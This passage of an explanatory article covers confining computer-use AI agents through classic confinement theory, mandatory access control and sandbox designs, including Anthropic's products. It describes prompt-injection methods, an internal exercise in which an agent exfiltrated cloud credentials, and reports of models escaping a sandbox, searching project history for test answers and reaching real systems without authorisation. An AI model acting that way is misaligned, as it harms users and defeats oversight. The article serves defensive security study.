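# Confining AI agents that operate graphical interfaces and read screens

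## What a computer-use agent can do, and what confining it means

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through the same graphical interface a person uses. It receives screenshots and responds with pointer movements, clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic released a version for its Claude models in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google now offer their own. These agents are appealing because they can operate software that offers no other means of access, such as an internal dashboard without a programming interface, or a phone simulator.

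An agent that reads whatever is on the screen can also type it somewhere else, which raises an old problem in computer security. *Confinement* means that a program can pass information only to those its policy allows. *Containment* means the practical measures, such as virtual machines and network limits, that restrict what an agent can reach or affect. An agent can be heavily contained and still not be confined, because a single approved website may be enough to leak a secret.

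### One turn of the cycle

The model acts on the computer only through an ordinary program that the operator writes or installs. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, gives the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The program sends the model the request and a list of available actions. After receiving a screenshot, the model replies that it will open the web browser and returns two calls, one for a left click at a given pixel position and one for another screenshot. The program performs the click, takes the new screenshot and sends it back. This repeats until the model replies in plain text with no further calls, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of turns.

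Claude has 17 such actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging, holding down a key, waiting, and zooming in on small print. It can return several at once, and the program runs them in order, stopping at the first failure. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic warns developers who want a human to confirm risky steps that the check must come before each action.

Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop, except that the first request already includes a screenshot. OpenAI also supports this loop, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends a variant in which the model writes a short script and the operator's program runs it. The script can contain loops and conditions, so one reply may include a series of clicks and the decisions between them.

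The screenshots go to the company that runs the model. Anthropic states that the operator's own environment stores the screenshots and the record of actions, and that Anthropic processes the images as they arrive, under its general data retention terms. OpenAI's examples turn off response storage, with a caution that this does not end every form of retention. Unless the program removes earlier screenshots, it sends them again with each new request, so a password shown on the third turn may still be sent to the model on the thirtieth. Any policy for such an agent must therefore count the model's provider as a permitted recipient. An operator who finds that unacceptable cannot use a remotely hosted model.

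### What else it can read

An agent may take in more than pixels. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, meant for tasks that stay inside web pages, also supplies the page's text, the open tabs and the *accessibility tree*. This tree is a structured description of buttons, links and text fields that exists mainly for screen readers, and on request it includes elements outside the visible part of the page. Operators can also turn on the browser's error console and its record of network requests, both of which are off by default.

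On a Mac, ordinary applications have the same kind of tree. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* attributes the abilities of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to an Apple feature that lets one application read the tree of any other open application. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex can also work with the clipboard in an application the user has approved. In Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, clipboard access is an extra permission that the user grants or refuses.

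The accessibility tree and the screenshot can differ. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that a web page's author can mark elements so that they drop out of the tree or attach to a different parent. A rule that lets the agent use one part of a page may then cover material that appears elsewhere. A defender who filters only the text or only the image leaves the other unfiltered, and the agent may read it.

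Where the agent runs matters at least as much. Anthropic's developer documentation assumes the agent runs on a separate virtual desktop in a container. The consumer product works on the user's own machine, and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude asks before it uses each application, and some, such as trading platforms, are off-limits from the start. But it can see anything visible in the applications it is allowed to use, including other people's private information.

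A computer-use agent can also act with the user's permissions. It inherits the browser cookies, access keys and personal files of whoever is logged in, whether or not the task needs them. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktops for agents, calls this *ambient authority*. On a standard set of desktop tasks, an unrestricted machine gave the agent access to more than 400 system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system) and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files, so most of the access an agent could misuse was unnecessary.

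### Lampson's problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, which Lampson called a *service*, on a shared computer. If the service calculates income tax, the customer has to give it confidential figures that its owner, who charges for its use, must not learn. Designers already knew how to stop a service from reading files it wasn't authorized to read. The difficulty was stopping it from leaking data the customer had deliberately given it. A leak is also harder to detect than a miscalculation, because it usually leaves no evidence such as a wrong answer.

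Lampson listed ways the service could leak the figures. The obvious ones are to remember them until its owner next calls it, write them to a file in the owner's directory, or send them to the owner in a message. Less obviously, the service could encode information in the amount of the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. If the system stops two programs from using a file at once, the service could open and close a file while the owner's program checks whether it is free. The service could also vary the load on the machine, changing the machine's speed, which another program could observe.

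Lampson sorted these examples into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A *storage* channel was anything the operating system keeps that the service can alter and an outside program can read. A *legitimate* channel, like the bill, was one the service was supposed to use. A *covert* channel was one not intended for communication at all, such as the load on the machine. Later writers widened the term *covert*. Gligor's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, adopts the official American definition, under which a covert channel is any channel through which a process can transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* records the resulting usage, in which storage and timing channels both count as covert, and concealing something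 inside permitted traffic is called information hiding.

| Route out | Lampson's term | Later term |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a shared file is free or in use | Storage channel | Covert storage channel |
| The amount on the bill | Legitimate channel | Permitted channel, with hidden content |
| The program's effect on the machine's speed | Covert channel | Covert timing channel |

A *storage channel* passes information through the state of a shared resource. Millen remembers learning of one at a meeting about an experimental secure system, where a highly classified process could use up the disk quota and a less classified process could detect that it was gone. Millen had just proved mathematically that the design satisfied its secrecy rules. The proof was sound, but the rules covered only reading and writing files, not using up the disk quota. A *timing channel* passes information through the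 timing of events. For example, one process varies how much processor time it takes, and another measures how long it has to wait.

Gligor distinguishes storage channels from timing channels only for consistency with the official criteria, because in theory they don't differ fundamentally. Changing how the two parties synchronise can turn one into the other. The distinction still helps defenders, who handle storage channels by separating state and timing channels by interfering with clocks and schedules.

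### Lampson's conditions, applied to an agent

Lampson's confinement rules start from the requirement that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Agent products are moving away from this. Claude's Cowork shares a memory with the chat product so that it can use what it already knows about the user. The memory leaves out topics such as health by default, which limits the potential harm, but Cowork still doesn't meet Lampson's requirement.

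*Total isolation*, the simplest rule that works, means that a confined program calls no other program. A program that takes a customer's figures, calculates the tax and returns the result would qualify if it called nothing else, not even the operating system. Lampson thought this quite impractical in 1973. It is impossible for an agent with a remote model, because every cycle begins with a call to another company's computers.

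*Transitivity* relaxes the rule by letting a confined program call another program that is either trusted or also confined. If the tax program uses an untrusted currency converter, the converter must be under the same restrictions. On a desktop, the agent calls every application it clicks in, and applications call each other. In Anthropic's example from its own product, the agent clicks a link in an email program and the link opens in Chrome, although the user never gave the agent permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening, so the web address and any data in it may already have gone out by the time the window is hidden.

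*Masking* addresses leaks through the bill by having the customer, not the service, determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Lampson compared this to a purchase order, in which the vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the sum, and the vendor can accept or refuse. OpenAI's developer guide gives a small example in which a model makes out a visitor's badge. The surrounding program allows the model only to type one particular name into one particular field and press one button, so the content of that channel is fixed before the agent starts. Few real tasks are like this. Someone who asks an agent to answer the week's email wants it to work out the replies, so they cannot specify them in advance.

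Finally, *enforcement* requires the operating system to make the program's effect on covert channels match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. If the customer specifies ten minutes for the tax calculation, it must take ten minutes whatever the figures are. Lampson considered this conceptually straightforward, though it might require substantial resources. Finding the channels was harder, and he doubted that any rigorous method could identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity.

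A customer who will tolerate some leakage can take the easier course of limiting how much the covert channels can carry. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that this limit protects less when the program can reason about what to send. An ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than a random part of the same record. A capable agent could pick out the most harmful fact, such as whether someone has a certain diagnosis. If the receiver already knows the question, the answer fits in a single bit, so the limit on leakage can hold without limiting the harm.

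The argument requires a sender that chooses strategically, a receiver with enough shared background to settle on the same fact, and a channel with enough room left to carry it. An ordinary capacity limit works as well as ever when the harm depends on the amount of data taken, as with a stolen customer database. Schroeder de Witt does not test the argument experimentally. The shared background seems easy to establish with computer-use agents, because an attacker who can plant instructions on a page can name the fact they want.

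### Why an agent might leak

Lampson set out to confine an *arbitrary* program, so the definition does not depend on why a program misbehaves. That makes it useful for agents, which go wrong for several unrelated reasons. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by where they start. In *user misuse*, the user directs the agent to do harm, out of malice or because they do not understand the command. In *model misbehaviour*, the agent does something harmful that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. *External attackers* reach the agent through the files, tools and networks it uses.

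*Prompt injection*, the attack most specific to agents, uses text or images that an agent reads to steer it away from its user's instructions. It works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen as one stream of input, with nothing that reliably marks which parts it should obey. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* gives three examples: an email from an address that resembles a trusted one, a forum post that redirects the agent to a different code repository, and a chat message in which a colleague presents a malicious step as a prerequisite for the task.

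Training substantially reduces the risk from such attacks. Anthropic reports that in one benchmark, single attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5 to 6%. The second figure matters if an attacker may try again, and it shows that training falls short of confinement, which is a claim about what a program *can* do.

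The sources of risk can also overlap. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the instructions, but the legitimate user submitted them, so defences based on detecting departures from the user's wishes could not catch the attack. A file boundary around the credentials or a network rule against the outside address would have stopped the theft without anyone having to identify who wrote the instructions.

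Such limits help only if they are actually in place. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

### Secrecy and integrity

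Lampson considered only *secrecy*, which for an agent concerns what can leave through it. Confining an agent also involves *integrity*, which concerns what can act on the agent, or through it on files, accounts and other people. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists data confidentiality and the integrity of execution as separate things to protect against an attacker who may control what is on the screen, in search results or on the clipboard.

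An agent can disclose private information even when no one is attacking it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 leading agents on tasks across email, calendars and to-do lists, where information from one part of a person's life did not belong in another. Twelve of the 15 disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios, and the average rate was 67.9%. Limiting network access would do little to prevent this, because the agent puts the information into a message it is allowed to send. The policy has to cover what the message contains and who receives it.

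Covert channels can also threaten integrity, by carrying signals into a program even when no secret gets out. Gligor gives the example of an accounts program that prints signed cheques. A trustworthy clerk starts it, but hidden code in the program picks up signals from an untrusted user elsewhere on the system, who can then decide whom the company pays. Gligor argues that covert channels matter wherever a *mandatory* policy, one that neither users nor programs can relax, sets a boundary against information flow in either direction.

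A computer-use agent is in the position of that accounts program every time it looks at a web page, and the input does not need a covert channel because the agent's job is to read the page. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* notes that the kind of action doesn't reveal much either, since the same left click can open a menu or approve a payment. One action often raises both questions. OpenAI tells developers that typing sensitive information into a form already counts as transmitting it, so a defender has to ask what the text is, who can read that field, and whether the instruction to fill it in came from the user or from the page.

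## Deciding what may flow where: mandatory access control

Whether an agent has leaked information depends on the policy that states who may have it. Most computers already enforce a kind of policy in which each file's owner decides who else may open it, and any program the owner starts can normally do whatever the owner can. Security engineers call this *discretionary* access control because it leaves the decisions to users.

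A discretionary policy cannot confine a program that runs with the user's permissions. If an agent may open the salary file and send email, it can mail the salaries to a stranger using only operations that the user is entitled to perform. The operating system cannot determine whether the user wanted them. Gligor makes this argument about Trojan horses, programs that do hidden harm alongside their advertised job, and sees no general remedy except a policy that users cannot override.

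For the same reason, the idea of a covert channel makes sense only under a mandatory policy. There is little point in searching for hidden routes if a Trojan horse can send a file out by an ordinary request. The policy also determines which routes count as covert. Suppose one policy forbids programs A and B to communicate, while another lets A send messages to B because B has the higher clearance. A signal from A to B through the disk quota violates the first policy, but under the second it may be an authorised message sent by an unusual route. Gligor adds that some covert channels will exist under any policy, so an operator cannot eliminate them all by choosing a different one.

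Discretionary rules still protect users from each other as long as the users' software is benign, but an agent that takes instructions from web pages does not meet that condition.

### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

Mandatory access control grew out of military paperwork. *Multilevel security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a US Air Force employee in the 1960s who had to log off, walk across a yard to another hut, show a pass to an armed guard and log on again to change from Confidential to Secret work. He did this over a dozen times a day. The Air Force wanted both kinds of work on one machine, but a cleared user might then run a program that copied secrets to a place where its uncleared author could read them.

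*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began the mathematical model that became standard for mandatory access control. The model divides a system into *subjects*, such as running programs, and *objects*, such as files. Each has a label made up of a level, such as Secret, and a set of categories, such as "nuclear". One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A program can read a file only if its label dominates the file's, so a program labelled "Secret, nuclear" can read a Secret file with no categories, but not one labelled "Secret, crypto".

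Bell and LaPadula's rules are *no reading up*, meaning that a program may read only objects its own label dominates, and *no writing down*, meaning that it may write only to objects whose labels dominate its own. A locked filing cabinet already prevents reading up. The ban on writing down, which they called the *\*-property* (pronounced "star property"), was the important innovation because it restrains a program that has read a secret legitimately. If a program can read one object and write to another, the second must be at least as secret as the first.

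Ken Biba reversed the rules in 1975 to protect integrity. Under Biba's rules, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself, or write to anything more trustworthy. In Anderson's example, ordinary users may read a heart monitor's calibration data, but only a technician may change it. In the table, *L* is a secrecy label, *I* an integrity label, *s* the program and *o* the object, and ≥ means "dominates".

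| Operation | Bell-LaPadula, for secrecy | Biba, for integrity |
|---|---|---|
| *s* reads *o* | L(s) ≥ L(o) | I(o) ≥ I(s) |
| *s* writes to *o* | L(o) ≥ L(s) | I(s) ≥ I(o) |

Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and changes only through a defined set of operations. Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, calls this the first widely discussed use of mathematical proof in the field.

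### A payroll window, a web page and an agent

Suppose an agent has to look up a new tax rate on a public web page and enter it in the payroll. The payroll window shows salaries, so its secrecy is High. The company pays people based on what the window contains, so its integrity is also High. The web page is Low for both because anyone can read it and the company doesn't control who writes it. When both the secrecy and integrity rules apply, the agent's own labels determine what it can do.

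| Agent's labels | Payroll window | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| High secrecy, High integrity | Read and write | No access |
| Low secrecy, Low integrity | No access | Read and write |
| High secrecy, Low integrity | Read only | Read only |

An agent that can read both the payroll window and the web page cannot write to either one. Bell-LaPadula stops it from typing into the web page because it might reveal a salary there. Biba stops it from typing into the payroll, since the figure it enters might be one that an attacker planted. The agent could still write to something both secret and untrusted, such as a draft for the payroll clerk.

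Labels that change as the agent works help only a little. Under the *high-water-mark* rule, a program starts at a low secrecy level and rises to the level of the most secret thing it has read, so the agent could fetch the web page before opening the payroll. But under the integrity version of the rule, a program falls to the level of the least trusted thing it has read. Reading the page would therefore lower the agent's integrity, and it still could not enter the rate. A screenshot of the whole desktop would change both labels at once, which is one reason to label and capture windows separately.

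On a real screen the rules are even more restrictive, because a computer-use agent can hardly read without writing. It scrolls the payroll by sending input to the window, and opens a web page by sending out an address, which could contain a salary. Some military systems compromise with *browse-down*, which lets a person on a High system view a Low website and click its links but not type text. The choice between two links can still convey a bit of information, and Anderson considers browse-down an ugly workaround that at best keeps honest people from careless mistakes.

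### What the ban on writing down closes

Lampson had shown how a borrowed program could store a customer's data where the program's author would later find it. In 1975 Steven Lipner, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, argued that the mandatory rules already developed for the military could prevent this. If the customer's data is High and the author has only Low access, the program must run at High to read the data, and everything it writes must also be High. The program therefore cannot leave a file or message that the author can read. It also cannot signal the author with a file lock, provided the system treats the lock as an object with its own label.

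So somebody has to find and label every place where the system stores state. Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a lecture that summarises Lipner's paper, describes this as difficult but possible. In Millen's story, the designers had not covered the disk quota.

Jerome Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that the high-water-mark rule can open a new storage channel, although Lipner had written that either this rule or the \*-property would close such channels. If less classified programs can detect that a file exists, even one they cannot read, a confined program can send a ten-bit message through the number of files it creates. The \*-property appeared to forbid creating files that could be detected this way, so Saltzer proposed renaming it the *confinement property*.

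File names cause a similar problem. If a Low user tries to create a file called "agents" and the system refuses because a High file already has that name, the refusal reveals that the High file exists. If the system allows it, two files have the same name, which is especially awkward in a database.

Information can also flow through a decision without anyone copying it. Williams gives Dorothy Denning's example, "if a = 0 then b := c". Someone who sees that *b* has not taken the value of *c* learns that *a* is not zero, although the program never copied *a*. In the same way, an agent that clicks "Approve" only when a salary is below some limit reveals something about the salary. *Noninterference*, a stricter property that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that nothing done at High affect what Low can see.

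Lipner's argument does not rule out timing channels, because programs can use them without writing to any labelled object. He suggested giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but doubted that this would work, since users can also tell the time outside the system. Closing these channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance, and might be impossible where programs share hardware.

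Engineers on Multics, an early time-sharing system with mandatory labels, ran into this problem. Multicians, a website of their recollections, describes one timing channel that was about as fast as email for short messages. To close another, the system would have had to reserve processor time for higher security levels and leave any unused time idle.

### The Orange Book, and why multilevel systems stayed rare

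The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. It graded products from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, and required a search for covert channels at the higher ratings.

| Class | Access control | Covert channel analysis |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | Discretionary | None |
| B1 | Mandatory labels added | None |
| B2 | Mandatory, for all resources | Thorough search for storage channels, with the maximum bandwidth of each measured or estimated |
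| B3 | As B2 | The same for timing channels |
| A1 | As B3 | Formal methods as part of the analysis |

The evaluators thought of B1 as "training wheels" and expected manufacturers to move on to the higher classes, but few did. According to figures in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), only 15 of the 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998 were at B2 or above, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it away to a security consultancy rather than keep selling it.

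Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and military users found them hard to work with. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with email at several classification levels, a system based on Bell-LaPadula was almost unusable. Labels also tended to become more restrictive over time. Anderson describes components that accumulated the labels of everything they handled, until no single user had the clearance to use them. Engineers then moved those components into the trusted computing base, making it larger and harder to check.

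Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* attributes the absence of multilevel features from commercial products to high development costs and a small user community. Many applications needed rewriting, and administrators needed special training, so customers often installed multilevel systems without using their multilevel features.

Britain's Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a stores system with two security levels, one for supplies such as jet fuel and the other for nuclear bombs. By the end, almost all the Secret information had stopped changing, so the RAF put it on a CD and locked it in a safe. As hardware became cheaper, governments generally chose separate machines for each level, with controlled links between them.

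### SELinux and Windows

Mandatory access control found a wider use in limiting the damage from a compromised program. The US National Security Agency developed SELinux, which has been part of mainstream Linux since version 2.6. It relies mainly on *type enforcement*, which assigns each process to a domain and each object to a type, and uses a table to set out what each domain may do with each type. In the mid-2000s, Linux distributions used SELinux to separate services, so that an attacker who took over the web server would not also gain control of the DNS server. Android later adopted SELinux too. SELinux can also enforce military-style labels, but Lipner saw little sign of that outside specialised national security work.

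Type enforcement is more flexible than Bell-LaPadula, but its tables are hard to write because the policy writer has to consider every combination of types. One shortcut is to run the system for a while, record what it does and block everything else. Anderson warns that this gives little assurance that the resulting policy is right.

Windows has used a partial version of Biba's rules since Vista. By default, a program cannot write to anything with a higher integrity label than its own. Internet Explorer and whatever it downloaded ran with the Low label. Microsoft left out the ban on reading less trustworthy data, partly because enforcing the full model would have meant asking users for confirmation even more often. The default also lets a Low program read most of the user's files. For a desktop agent, this protects the system from alteration but does little to keep the user's documents secret.

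### Labels that applications define

A military administrator defines the levels and categories centrally. A desktop agent needs narrower labels, such as "this customer's correspondence", which no administrator will have set up in advance. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) presents Asbestos, a research operating system that lets any process create its own label category, called a *compartment*. That process may release data from the compartment and may pass that right to other processes.

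Each process in Asbestos has a *send label*, which records what it has been exposed to, and a *receive label*, which limits what it will accept. Process P may send a message to Q only if P's send label is within Q's receive label. When the message arrives, Q's send label rises to cover P's.

The team tested the design on a web server with thousands of users. Under ordinary label rules, a server process would quickly pick up several users' labels and then be unable to reply to any of them. Asbestos avoids this by keeping isolated state for each user within one process, which takes about one and a half pages of memory per user. An agent that handles several people's affairs would need something similar, such as a fresh session for each person.

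Labels that rise automatically can leak information. Whether a message arrives depends on the labels at that moment, so a sender who learned the outcome could learn something about them. Asbestos therefore does not report to the sender whether the message arrived. Efstathopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that any system that checks labels while programs run can still leak information when a check fails. They aimed to make exploiting such a leak require several processes, so that a later version could slow the leak by limiting how fast programs create processes.

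Several people who had worked on Asbestos helped design two later systems, HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007), which were meant to remove this channel. In both systems, a process's label changes only when the process requests it. Flume, which added such labels to ordinary Linux, adopted explicit requests because automatic changes turn the labels into covert channels. A process therefore has to raise its label before it reads something secret. That is awkward for a computer-use agent, because the contents of a screenshot are unknown until the agent reads it. The operator would have to label the windows in advance or treat every screenshot as sensitive.

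### How much authority a desktop agent needs

A mandatory policy for an agent also has to specify what each task may access. *TClone* measured ambient authority while an agent and a person did the same tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in browsers, office programs and other applications. Both needed only a small set of files and system calls, which depended on the application.

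TClone turns this finding into a policy. It records the files, devices and system calls that each application uses while a person operates it, and uses that record as the agent's allowlist. SELinux enforces the limits on files and devices, and seccomp, another Linux mechanism, limits the system calls. The agent takes no part in writing its own profile, so an injected instruction cannot widen it. The method has gaps because agents also run scripts and automation tools that people do not use directly. Installing software or changing system settings requires irregular access, which TClone leaves to a separate policy. The evaluation measured speed and memory use, so it does not show how many leaks the profiles would stop.

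*Ajar* (2026) points out that records of normal use also have the weakness of omitting the dangerous privileges, because a normal run never exercises them. It measures how tightly five existing agent defences grant privileges by presenting each with calls that the run did not make and checking which ones it would allow. An allowlist of files can also grant too much access even when every entry is necessary. A browser needs its login cookies in ordinary use, and those cookies may unlock every account the user has.

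Agents can also have excess authority outside the desktop. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a common type of access token for code repositories that lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting the details of each action, such as the recipient or the amount, and how much data goes back to the model. It suggests judging such controls by how often they refuse legitimate actions as well as by how many attacks they prevent. Some systems work out permissions from the wording of the user's request. Such a policy is not mandatory, because an attacker who manipulates the prompt may be able to widen the permissions beyond what the user intended.

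### Who may relax a label

Even a well-chosen policy becomes restrictive once an agent has read something sensitive. Under the high-water-mark rule, a program that has read a "Secret, crypto" file and then a "Secret, nuclear" one can no longer write to the temporary files it created earlier. Under the same rule, an office agent that opens a medical letter could not search the web or answer a public enquiry for the rest of the session.

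Useful work therefore depends on someone being able to relax the labels, but Bell and LaPadula's original rules did not specify who. John McLean demonstrated the gap with an imaginary design called System Z, which obeyed both rules but let any user ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily. David Bell objected that changing labels was not a valid operation in the model, and McLean replied that the rules did not explicitly forbid it. Later versions added a *tranquility* property. Its strict form prohibits any label change while the system is running, and its weaker form prohibits only changes that violate the policy.

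Real systems let *trusted subjects* relax labels. The classic example is a word processor that helps an intelligence analyst cut a Top Secret document down to a Secret one. Bell-LaPadula cannot show that such a program is safe, because the program has to break the model's rules to do its job. According to Lipner's history, the systems were unusable without such exceptions, but the mathematical guarantee no longer held once they were allowed. In Asbestos, an application can give a program the right to release only one user's data, so an attacker who takes over that program cannot expose everyone else's.

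A computer-use agent should not hold this power, because content on a web page could lead the agent to use it. In the payroll example, a small separate program could accept a single percentage from the agent, check that it is plausible and ask the clerk to confirm it against an official source. The program would raise the integrity of that one number without letting the agent type anything else into the payroll.

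Releasing secrets is harder to supervise, because the person approving a release may not see everything it contains. When analysts paste part of a Top Secret satellite photograph into a Secret report, they may first have to pass it through filters or lossy compression, in case malicious software has hidden information in it. A clerk who approves an agent's email can check the facts it states, but would probably not notice information hidden in its wording.

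## Giving the agent its own machine and limiting its network

Labels and permissions restrain an agent only if it cannot tamper with the software that checks them. Operators therefore run the agent inside a boundary enforced from outside. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, groups these boundaries by where they lie. Some rely on the host computer's *kernel*, the core of its operating system, to block forbidden requests. Others lie inside the managed environment of a programming language, such as the one that runs Java programs. A *virtual machine* gives the agent its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel must still get past the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host.

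*SideKernel* reports that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox, though its evidence for this is anecdotal. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, cites a test in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded against agents without such isolation.

### Three designs from one company

In May 2026 Anthropic described the boundaries around three of its products. The chat product claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that uses gVisor, a second, smaller kernel that sits between the program and the host's kernel. Claude Code, the coding agent, runs on the developer's machine in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Cowork, for general office work, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

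| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork, original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the user | Nothing on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing | One folder the user selects, and Claude's settings folder |
| Where credentials sit | On the user's computer, out of reach | Often in ordinary files that the agent can read | In the host's password store, with only a limited session token inside |
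| What a failure could reach | Anthropic's servers and other customers' sessions | The project, and anything readable if the network is open | The selected folder, and any services the user connects |

The claude.ai container is the safest option for the user but the least useful, because its files disappear after the session and it cannot work on anything stored on the user's computer. To prepare it, Anthropic mostly used conventional server security to protect the company and its customers from each other.

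The other two designs differ mainly in how much they rely on the user's technical judgment. A developer can usually tell whether a shell command is dangerous, but an office worker often can't, so Anthropic wanted Cowork's boundary to hold without users answering technical questions. Users can also make the shared folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions.

Claude Code has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides whether to run each command inside it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. In Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user, and nothing outside had the authority to grant an exception. Four of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms depended on the virtual machine's own kernel. The other two worked from outside, so they would keep working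 even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

### What approvals contribute

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's permission to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of these requests, and the company found that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Someone who approves nearly every request can easily get used to clicking "yes", although the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless.

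The operating-system sandbox lets the agent write within the project folder without asking and blocks the network by default. It reduced permission prompts by 84%, but Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions it prevented. The sandbox protects users by limiting what the agent can do, although people may also read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Experienced users let Claude act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often in the middle of a task. They seem to watch for the agent going off course instead of checking each step. Anthropic expects this monitoring to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

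Anthropic has also automated some approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks each command. It catches about 83% of overeager actions, such as going beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because it misses roughly one overeager action in six, Anthropic recommends the mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

An approval prompt protects the user only if it appears before the software acts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had consented. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could start a program. Anthropic now delays reading and running such material until the user has agreed.

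Approval would have been little help in the internal exercise where Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, because the employee had pasted in the prompt. Anthropic comments that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The sandboxed version of Claude Code would have relied on its network block to stop the theft, since the agent could still have read the credentials. In Cowork's virtual machine, the credentials file would not have been there to read.

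After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

The *agent loop* is the program that runs the cycle of screenshots and actions. Cowork's loop at first ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem.

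Anthropic also moved local *MCP servers* out of the virtual machine. These programs connect an agent to other software through a shared protocol. Some had to communicate with databases or other programs on the host anyway, and the servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine. Administrators now decide which ones to allow, as they would with any other software.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network available to any code the agent runs. That argument does not cover the loop itself, which in local sessions reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages directly from the user's device, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The application's own permission checks govern those actions, so a flaw in the checks could expose parts of the computer that the original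 virtual machine could not access.

By October 2026, Cowork had moved its sessions to the cloud by default, with the loop and the code running together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Only existing desktop installations could still run sessions locally. Each cloud sandbox holds tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic's servers make the calls to connected services, so the credentials for those services never enter the sandbox.

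Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends, but the memory that Cowork shares with ordinary chats remains. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* notes that local sessions do not use this memory. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction can persist in stored memory and load each time the agent starts. If that happens, a new sandbox would contain the attacker's text from the start.

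A cloud session can also reach the user's local files, browser and screen through the desktop application while it is open. Anthropic cautions that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does. This caution applies especially to computer use on the user's own desktop, which has no sandbox. There, the agent clicks in the user's real email program and sends messages from the user's real account, wherever the agent's loop runs. A virtual machine can contain a computer-use agent only if the applications the agent operates are also inside the virtual machine.

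### A cloud browser and a second desktop

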